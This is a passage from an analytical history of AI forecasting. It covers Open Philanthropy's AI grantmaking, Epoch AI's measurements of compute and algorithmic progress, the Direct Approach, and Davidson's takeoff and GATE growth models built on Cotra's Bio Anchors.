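| 2022 | over $650 million | no separate total | – |
| 2023 | over $750 million | no separate total | – |
| 2024 | – | $168 million | technical safety, security and building the field |
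| 2025 | more than 50% above 2024 | $351 million | same as 2024 |
| 2026 | – | on course for over $1 billion | same as 2024 |

The totals for all grants come from the organisation's annual reviews, and the AI figures from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The later AI figures may leave out some policy grants, so the rise since 2021 is only approximate. Cook and Corlouer gave two totals for Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2022, $157 million and $243.5 million, without explaining the difference.

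Open Philanthropy's grants against catastrophic risks, mainly from AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Alexander Berger (2023), who ran the organization with Karnofsky, attributed this growth to the fields maturing enough to use more money, rather than to the report, which came out during this period. He wrote that the main limit on spending had been the number and size of good projects. In her 2021 question-and-answer thread, Cotra explained that investigating a grant took a lot of work, so grantmakers preferred funding senior researchers who could manage and mentor others over reviewing many small applications from newcomers. An earlier forecast date for transformative AI makes such researchers more valuable without increasing their number.

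In 2022, Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half, largely because its main donors held a lot of Meta stock. After FTX then collapsed, Open Philanthropy helped some of the charities that had lost their funding, but it also raised the standard for its own catastrophic-risk grants and paused new commitments until early 2023. Cotra had shortened her median timeline by ten years only months earlier, so a pause would have been surprising if timelines had controlled the budget, as Yudkowsky later alleged.

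By early 2024, Open Philanthropy had recovered half its losses and planned to roughly double its catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years. Berger (2024) gave the reasons in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*:

- The fall in assets was a stronger reason to cut global health grants. Many of these were close to the minimum standard, so a small rise in the standard excluded a lot of them, while the best catastrophic-risk grants were far above it.
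- Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. Losing it more than halved the money it expected the field to have. By the organisation's usual rule, halving a field's funding doubles the value of an extra dollar.
- Governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, and rapid progress had led Berger to expect larger effects from AI.

The last reason is the closest to a forecast, but Berger based it on recent advances and public attention, not on a date. Some of his colleagues were less surprised by the advances because they had already given them a high probability. Their view is consistent with Cotra's report, though Berger did not mention the report.

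Staffing slowed Open Philanthropy's response. Its catastrophic-risk grants had grown sevenfold while the number of people working on them only doubled, and in 2023 the organisation expanded this team more than its grants. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 but had moved too slowly. He blamed difficulty hiring senior people, disappointing results from earlier technical grants, and slowness to notice that better models were making such research more useful. Cotra, whose forecast had made the best-known case for taking early AI seriously, had managed these grants until that year.

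In his 2025 review, Berger also treated the date as a reason to reconsider the pace of spending. Timelines seemed to have shortened, and he called it a central, open question whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster. The answer depended largely on whether grantmakers could find enough good projects quickly. In 2025 the organisation, called Coefficient Giving by the end of that year, more than doubled its AI grants and increased its total giving by just over half.

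By 2026 shorter timelines had become an explicit reason for larger grants. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, more than four times Open Philanthropy's AI total for 2021. It also made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking said her timelines had shortened mostly because of rapid progress in capabilities, coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. She expected most of the work to be worthwhile even if transformative AI took longer, and wanted charities to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. Staff time was still the main limit on growth.

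## New datasets on compute and algorithms, from 2022

Open Philanthropy also paid for better measurements of the trends Cotra had studied least. Her forecast of algorithmic progress had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she had chosen a rough halving time for the price of compute. Most of the new data came from Epoch AI, whose founders started collecting it before Epoch existed.

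### How Epoch AI began

In 2020 Jaime Sevilla started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen. According to Henshall (2024), *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, he noticed during the COVID-19 restrictions that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computation and data each notable model had used. Sevilla then paused his doctorate and asked for volunteers. The group published its first results in early 2022 and decided at a retreat that April to become an organisation.

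Epoch AI's seven founders included Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho and Marius Hobbhahn, who later reworked Cotra's model. Davidson was one of its two advisers. In June, *Announcing Epoch* set out two lines of work: measuring trends in machine learning and building models to forecast transformative AI. The trends would supply inputs for the forecasting models, which would help show which trends most needed measuring.

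The founders stated their debt to Bio Anchors most clearly in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which Sevilla posted on LessWrong in March 2022. The article kept Cotra's biological estimates of how much compute developers would need, but replaced her forecast of how much they could afford with a projection from 70 years of recorded training runs. In May, Ho published a visual guide to the report, and Cotra gave detailed comments on the guide. Ho wrote that few people had probably read the whole draft, which ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices, but he believed it had strongly influenced many AI safety researchers. He had also heard that people were using its results in AI governance.

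But the founders were also reacting against the way people had been forecasting AI. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Besiroglu recalled that people who thought about the big picture had not been rigorous and had argued by analogy with evolution or the human brain. He did not name Cotra. Sevilla said he started collecting the data because nobody else was doing it, so he might have started without Bio Anchors.

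Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Bio Anchors, has been Epoch AI's main source of grants throughout. It was already funding Sevilla when he published the first dataset, and it gave Epoch AI $1.96 million in June 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists that grant under its work on risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists eight more grants from the same funder, which bring the total to about $48 million by October 2026. Almost half of that came in a single grant of $22.7 million that month. Epoch AI also has smaller donors and paying clients.

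### Measuring training compute

The first dataset, from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experimental results, improve on earlier systems and meet a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onwards were too new for such tests, so the researchers used their own judgement.

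Many developers had not reported how much compute they used, so the researchers estimated it from the number of operations in one pass through the network or from how long the chips had run. They counted only the final training run, leaving out experiments and failed attempts.

They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. Their two estimation methods had differed by about a factor of two on systems where they could compare them.

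| Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The large-scale systems, starting with AlphaGo, came from big companies and used roughly 100 times as much compute as other systems of their time. The researchers first picked them out by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff that gave the same selection. They were not confident that the two groups were distinct.

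Over a ten-year forecast, a doubling time of 5.7 months multiplies compute about two million times, while one of 9.9 months multiplies it about 4,500 times. Forecasters of transformative AI care most about the largest training runs, for which the researchers had the least data. For record-setting systems after 2015, the researchers found a doubling time of about a year with two later versions of AlphaGo included, and about seven and a half months without them.

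The same problem helps explain why earlier estimates disagreed. OpenAI researchers had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using 15 systems. Another analyst found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Both estimates used small samples and fitted one trend to systems that Sevilla and colleagues divided into two groups.

Sevilla and Edu Roldán updated the estimate in 2024 and found that the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, or doubling every 5.9 months. This is close to the 2022 estimate for regular-scale systems.

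### Turning chip speed into a price

Training compute combines two of Cotra's inputs, the size of the budget and the price of computation. To forecast these separately, Epoch AI needed to know how much computation a dollar buys. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had projected the speed of the best graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips on which developers train most large models. Epoch AI converted these speeds into prices for a 2023 timeline model:

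FLOP per dollar = speed × useful life ÷ price of the chip

A chip's useful life depends on how quickly newer chips make it obsolete. Epoch AI set it at 1.2 / (r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in speed. If speed grows by 30% a year, a chip lasts three years. A $5,000 chip that performs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP a second for three years provides about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This was Epoch AI's figure for 2023, and Cotra had assumed the same for 2025.

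The estimate of a chip's useful life has a large effect on the price forecast. If chips stopped improving, the formula would give each one a life of 12 years, and a dollar would buy four times as much computation. Epoch AI also allowed for a gain of up to 250-fold from chips becoming more specialised. It took the speed of that gain from a poll of its own staff, so the forecast still depended partly on judgement, even with better data on chips.

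### Inferring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because newer models usually have more parameters and training data as well as better methods. A researcher has to work out how well an older method would have performed with the newer model's resources.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this with about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They collected results from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. All the results measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models from any paper, which removed about 50 near-duplicates.

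They separated the effects of size, data and date in four steps:

1. **Start with a scaling law.** This is an equation that predicts a model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token. In the version they used most, loss = A / N^α + B / D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants.
2. **Add the date.** They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more useful by a fixed percentage every year. A newer model therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it really has.
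3. **Fit the equation to all the models together.** Models of different sizes from the same year show the effect of size. Models of similar size from different years show the effect of better methods.
4. **Convert the result into compute.** Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so gains from parameters and data multiply. If the usefulness of each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

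The central estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Over a decade, the gain would be about 340-fold at the slow end of the range and about 100 million-fold at the fast end. The ten best of the around 90 versions of the equation tested gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval.

The trend implied that improvements in algorithms from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it still contributed more. Ho's guide had described algorithmic gains as comparatively small because the best figure available in 2022 was the 44-fold gain in image recognition.

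Ho and colleagues warned that they had not seen a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models in their data. Step 3 is the weak point because developers introduced new methods and larger training runs at the same time, so the equation can attribute gains from scale to algorithms. In a 2025 critique, Whitfill argued that correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold. The method also counts better training data as better algorithms, and leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

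The calculation resembles Cotra's use of effective compute, but Ho and colleagues credited the idea to Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, among other work. Cotra had also used that study, which may explain the resemblance.

### Does one yearly rate make sense?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements directly. The researchers replaced modern components of a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to train to the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures funded this work too.

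They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers largely replaced after 2017. With all the improvements they tested, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Multiplying the gains from the separate experiments gives 21.7 times less, which is an overestimate because the improvements partly overlap.

The gap between the two types of network widened as they grew. At one level of loss the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, but at a lower, better level it was 29 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to a typical large training run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and divided the total gain into three parts:

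- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from following the Chinchilla study's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, instead of OpenAI's advice from 2020
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

Together these give a gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law implies over ten years.

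If this is right, algorithms can seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. For example, if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^0.35, where C is training compute, then using about four times as much compute each year increases that advantage by a little over 60% a year. In one of the paper's examples, measured progress was 63% a year relative to LSTMs and zero relative to ordinary transformers.

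The second comparison is more relevant to Bio Anchors, since Cotra measured progress from the methods of 2020, when transformers were already standard. A rate that includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers would be too high for her model, unless researchers find another architecture with a similar advantage.

A slowdown in spending would also be more serious if algorithmic progress depends on scale. In Cotra's model, if budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips would still add 0.4 doublings a year, and better algorithms would add another 0.5 under the medium-horizon anchor. If all algorithmic gains followed the C^0.35 pattern, better algorithms would add only 0.14. Gundlach and colleagues made the same criticism of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and Epoch AI's economic growth model GATE, which assume smooth gains at any level of compute.

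Their breakdown is provisional. Their largest networks had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope would change them a lot. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. The researchers did not test different training data.

Much of the remaining progress may have come from data. In Epoch AI's podcast, Besiroglu attributed most progress to many small improvements, and his colleague Ege Erdil thought changes in architecture since the first transformers had been fairly minor. Both stressed details that companies rarely publish, such as how they select and filter data. Their view is compatible with one very large gain from the transformer in 2017 and many small ones since. But if data has driven recent progress, a rate that combines data with algorithms can't show how long that progress will last, and neither can an experiment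 that holds data fixed.

### The Direct Approach

While some researchers at Epoch AI measured Cotra's trends, Barnett and Besiroglu tried to replace her anchors. Epoch AI published their method, the *Direct Approach*, in April 2023. It uses the scaling laws of language models, rather than comparisons with brains or evolution, to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. Cotra had considered extrapolating performance directly but rejected the idea because she did not know which measure of performance to use.

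Barnett's explanation in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* starts from the claim that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model must be competent, because any flaw would give it away. He used scientific papers as his main example. The calculation for an average paper, with Epoch AI's central inputs, goes like this:

1. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The model has to write that much without an expert being able to identify it reliably.
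2. Human experts are imperfect judges. Epoch AI's median guess was that they need 53 times as much text as a perfect judge, so the model only has to fool a perfect judge for about 105 tokens.
3. Even a perfect predictor of text has some loss, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. A model's loss above this minimum equals the average evidence that each token gives the judge. A perfect judge who starts at even odds needs about 1.76 units of evidence to become 90% confident. The model's extra loss can therefore be at most 1.76 / 105, or about 0.017.
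4. The Chinchilla scaling law then gives the cheapest training run that reaches this loss. It needs about 4 × 10¹³ parameters, 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens and 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

This result is close to Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor, but small changes to the inputs change it greatly. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the required compute by about 90. Epoch AI estimated that human judges are about 10 to 290 times slower, and the result varies by almost ten orders of magnitude across that range. Barnett's own central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP. He had criticised Cotra's distribution for being too wide to be informative, and his method had the same problem. He thought it would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he suspected existing models were even worse.

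The calculation gives an upper limit, since a model could do excellent science without writing like a human. Epoch AI allowed for this by moving its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time. An estimate of 10³¹ FLOP, for instance, became about 10²⁹·³. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) pointed out that even the upper limit is valid only if scaling laws continue to hold.

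A commenter on Barnett's post argued that AI companies had probably already trained their models on all the scientific papers they could get, so training on more web pages might keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science. The constants in the scaling law are also uncertain. According to *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the Chinchilla law, and correcting them brought the forecast date forward.

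Epoch AI used the rest of Cotra's structure to get from a compute requirement to a date, and called Bio Anchors the most similar earlier work. Another commenter called this structure the "useful core" of Bio Anchors and thought the new method was a worthy alternative to comparisons with the brain.

The model's dates were much earlier than Cotra's. It gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Its median was 2029, although Henshall reported it as 2033 in June 2024. Epoch AI did not present these figures as its researchers' own views, and Sevilla told Henshall that the team's personal forecasts ranged from a decade to a century away. The compute requirement had a new source, but several other inputs, including the limit on algorithmic progress, came from polls of Epoch AI's staff.

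### Recent growth rates and other users

Epoch AI and its researchers have published these estimates at different times, and they do not all measure the same kind of growth.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1-fold | 2024 |
| Gain from better language-model algorithms | about 2.7-fold | March 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | November 2026 |
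| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | November 2026 |

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These are company totals, whereas Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run. The same page puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars, far above the $5,000 in the 2023 timeline model. A more expensive chip can still make computation cheaper if it is fast enough, so the higher price alone does not give a new value for FLOP per dollar.

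By 2025 Epoch AI no longer described its purpose mainly as forecasting transformative AI. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the organization aimed to improve society's understanding of where AI was heading, and that up-to-date data mattered for investment and governance. Its staff now track chips and supercomputers as well as models, and test what AI systems can do.

Many of the people who use the data don't need a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The Dutch government cited Epoch AI's work in its plans for generative AI, and the British government and the EU's AI Office have consulted its staff. Heim told Henshall that the database of models had been invaluable to policymakers setting compute thresholds. The Electric Power Research Institute worked with Epoch AI on how much electricity AI training will need, and Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological risks,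 paid Epoch AI to track AI models trained on biological data. Investment firms are clients too. Sequoia Capital Global Equities commissioned research on trends in reinforcement learning, and Bridgewater's AIA Labs paid for consultations.

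## Models of takeoff and economic growth, 2021–2026

Bio Anchors estimates when one sufficiently large training run will become affordable. It leaves out the years before then, when weaker AI may already do much of the world's paid work and help researchers build its successors. Shulman had persuaded Cotra that this was a serious omission. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) modeled the feedback from AI helping to build its successors and estimated how quickly AI would go from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it.

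Before building his takeoff model, Davidson published a report in 2021 on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and according to Open Philanthropy, Davidson found it plausible that the rate could be ten times higher by 2100 if AI could replace people in most jobs. An engineer who helped build the takeoff model later recalled that Davidson had the basic version in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing how robust the results were. The argument is therefore about a year older than ChatGPT, although most readers first saw it in 2023.

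### What Davidson measured

Davidson defined takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. By AGI he meant one system, or many working together, that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Several of these words have particular meanings in his report:

- **Cognitive tasks** include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that depends on the brain. A plumber's choice of how to fix a leak counts, but turning the wrench does not.
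- **Percentages** depend on pay. A task's weight is the share of all earnings that people received for doing it in 2020.
- **Readily** means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made this a priority.
- **Automate** means that there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

Roughly half of world output goes to workers, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Davidson admitted that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. A single invention such as self-driving cars might reach 5%, while at 50% the transformation could already be well under way.

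Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explained why speed matters for strategy. A fast takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point when it is too late to act. It also gives researchers less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and gives rivals less time to catch up with the leading developer.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a forum post about the report, states that the framework "was inspired by and builds upon" Cotra's work on Bio Anchors. Kokotajlo wrote most of the post's description of the framework. Davidson started with Cotra's probability distribution for the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. He shifted it up by one order of magnitude, because automating every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy, and cut the probability of a requirement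 above the evolution anchor from 10% to 4%. His median was about 10³⁶ FLOP.

### From a gap in compute to a number of years

Davidson then estimated how much less compute would be needed for AI that could do only 20% of the tasks, a difference he called the effective FLOP gap. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, so if AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute, AI that can do 20% of the tasks needs 10³².

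The evidence for this guess was weak, as he acknowledged. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he thought two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of human brains gives a smaller estimate. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large would, "extrapolating heroically", add about 120 points. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, which implies a gap of two orders of magnitude.

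Cotra's horizon lengths, by contrast, suggested a large gap in training compute between the easiest and hardest tasks. If models can learn the easiest 20% of tasks from feedback after ten seconds but need a month of experience per attempt for the hardest, the difference in horizon length alone accounts for more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson considered a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

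The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast the largest training run grows. As in Bio Anchors, its effective compute is the product of three quantities, so their growth rates add up:

Growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

Spending on the largest training run can rise if the world buys more AI chips or if a developer uses a larger share of the existing ones for a single run. Raising the share is quick, but it has a limit. Davidson estimated that, without any help from AI, the largest run would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share was rising and 0.4 afterwards.

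Suppose the share can rise tenfold. It contributes 0.3 of the 0.7 orders of magnitude each year, so it reaches its limit after 3.3 years, when the run has grown by 2.3 orders of magnitude. The rest of the gap then takes two and a half years per order of magnitude. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the results are:

| Gap, in orders of magnitude | AI can do 20% of tasks at | Takeoff without help from AI |
|---|---|---|
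| 2 | 10³⁴ FLOP | 3 years |
| 4 | 10³² FLOP | 7.5 years |
| 6 | 10³⁰ FLOP | 12.5 years |
| 8 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 17.5 years |

A wider gap makes takeoff slower, but in the full model it also makes AGI arrive sooner. The requirement for AGI stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, while useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up the remaining progress. Among people who accept that requirement, those who expect a very gradual takeoff should therefore expect AGI sooner than those who expect a sudden one.

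### How automation feeds back into progress

Cotra had projected that chip prices and algorithms would improve at set rates, but in Davidson's model their improvement depends on research. From past data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative hardware research leads to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research leads to 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. He assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" to AI's value once it could automate about 6% of tasks, and would then increase their research budgets much faster.

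AI adds to this research as it automates more tasks. Davidson adapted a standard economic model in which output requires many different tasks, and a shortage of one can hold back the rest. If AI automates half of them, people can move to the other half and do twice as much of each. AI at least matches that on the tasks it has taken over, so output doubles. Developers can also run far more AI workers than there were people in those jobs, but the benefit is limited because some work still depends on humans. For a share x of tasks automated, output rises by a factor between these two values:

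Minimum = 1 / (1 − x)

Maximum = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson's guess of −0.5 gives an exponent of 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies it by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% by 4 to 64.

The same calculation applies to a year's research. More research produces better chips and algorithms, which allow larger training runs, and the resulting AI automates more research. Economic growth adds to the loop by increasing the money available for chips. In Davidson's simulations, AI's contribution shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

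### Davidson's results

The full model included delays and other complications that lengthened takeoff without AI's help from 8 years to about 12. With AI's help and Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasted 5 years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he found plausible, and the median fell to about 3 years. This was partly because he redrew any combination of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which removed many wide gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

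| Percentile | Year of AGI in the simulations | Takeoff in the simulations | Davidson's own estimate of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 20 years |

His own range was wider than the simulated one. He gave more probability to a takeoff of under a year, because AI's abilities might jump suddenly, but he also expected delays in gathering data and putting AI to use that the model left out.

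Davidson agreed with Christiano that AI progress would probably be continuous, but showed that continuous growth could still let AI automate most of the economy's cognitive work within a few years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, compared this forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying. Earlier writers had often treated gradual progress as slow. Christiano, for example, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year.

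In Davidson's comparison, his model's median of 2043 was ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors date of 2053. With the inputs he thought most likely, help from AI accounted for about six years of the difference between the two models, and faster growth in spending for about two. The table shows his comparison for three fixed requirements.

| Training requirement | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors date | Davidson's date |
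|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays the Bio Anchors date by 19 years but Davidson's by only 12, because he paired harder requirements with wider gaps, which give AI more time to speed up its own development. Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, while Davidson's are for the automation of virtually all cognitive work, so the comparison understates how much his model shortens the timeline.

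The requirement still affected takeoff speed more than any other input he tested, including the gap itself. When he reran the simulations with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for AGI moved to late 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. Cotra's most uncertain number therefore had a large effect on forecasts of takeoff speed, which she had not tried to estimate. The growth rates also mattered. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 check that replaced several of them with measured rates moved the model's AGI date to 2030.

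### GATE and the economics of investment

Davidson chose by hand how fast spending would grow once the world "woke up". In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) tried to derive that growth rate from economic incentives. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, came from Epoch AI, whose staff had also written the code for Davidson's model. Sevilla and Roldán worked on both models.

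GATE models an economy in which a single planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the division that maximizes the value people get from consumption over time. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, which increases output and leaves more to invest. Expanding chip production quickly is expensive, and old chips wear out or become obsolete.

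The training requirement comes from Cotra and the idea of a gap from Davidson. With the default inputs, AI can do about 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches roughly 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. Its share then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵:

Share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6

At 10³³·⁵ FLOP, halfway across the gap, AI can do 55% of tasks. GATE also lets a smaller model make up for some missing training by running for longer on each task. By default, using 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as a training run ten times larger, up to a limit of 100,000 times as much computation. At that limit, a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough for full automation, though the hardest tasks take a lot of computation.

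| | Bio Anchors | Davidson | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central requirement | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (medium horizon) | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP |
| Automation before that point | not modelled | 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP | gradual from about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP |
| Progress in chips and algorithms | set rates | depends on research by people and AI | depends on research spending |
| Growth in AI spending | assumed, up to a cap | assumed, faster after "wake-up" | chosen by the planner |

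By default, GATE assumes that full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, which Erdil and colleagues called a rough central estimate from Cotra's report. Users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. But Cotra's estimate assumed 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures algorithmic progress from 2025. Erdil and colleagues mention no adjustment for the five years in between when they explain the figure. At the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models, those years would cut the requirement about 140-fold, to around 10³⁴·³ FLOP. The default therefore probably makes full automation look further away than Cotra's own framework would.

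In the results Epoch AI announced for its *GATE* model (2025), investment in computing exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year. The model's planner invests long before AI earns much because the model assumes it can foresee the value of full automation.

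That foresight also leads to the model's least believable result, in which the planner, with the default inputs, immediately spends a fifth of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative description. In the model's documentation, it adds that they are conditional forecasts and not its own predictions. In its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch AI later described GATE as the most complete macroeconomic model of AI that it knew of, but said it still needed calibrating with real-world data.

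Erdil and colleagues compare their approach to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 working paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which also assumes that AI trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks. This similarity does not show that the paper drew on Cotra, because economists had modelled automation task by task long before Bio Anchors. Davidson thought his own version was closest to one by the economist Robin Hanson from around 2000. Davidson's model and GATE have a more specific link to Cotra, since both use a numerical requirement taken from her work.

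### Tasks that hold back growth

Many objections to these models concern the work AI cannot yet do. If a hospital automates its records and diagnoses but still needs people to move patients, faster diagnosis helps only until the wards are full. In Davidson's formula, ρ controls how severe this bottleneck is, and there is little evidence for its value. GATE's default of −0.65 comes from estimates of how well capital and labour substitute for each other in the American economy, not from observations of AI doing part of a job.

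GATE allows values from −5 to −0.2. In Davidson's formula, automating half of all tasks could raise output at most 2.3 times with a value of −5 and at most 64 times with a value of −0.2. A reader who expects strong bottlenecks can therefore accept all of Davidson's assumptions about compute and still expect modest growth until very late in takeoff.

Epoch AI replied by making GATE's assumptions more pessimistic. It cut the planner's expected return from research, made the planner unsure how far automation could go, and stopped workers from moving to new tasks when AI took over their old ones. With all three changes, the simulated economy still grew 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux*. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on perfect foresight or easy job changes.

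The evidence about physical work is weaker. GATE assumes that AI without a body can eventually replace people in every task, but in practice much physical work would require robots. Davidson addressed this by reserving some tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI could replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold. Further growth would require more factories and machines, or better technology.

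GATE also assumes that technology outside AI does not improve, so AI scientists never discover a better battery or drug. Erdil and colleagues thought this might make their growth estimates too low.

### Valuing partial automation

Both models require an estimate of the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, which nobody can measure directly. Davidson inferred from estimates of the AI market, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks when he wrote. But sales are a poor guide to ability, because a company may take years to reorganise work around a capable system, and because people pay less for a task when AI makes it cheap, even as they use more of it.

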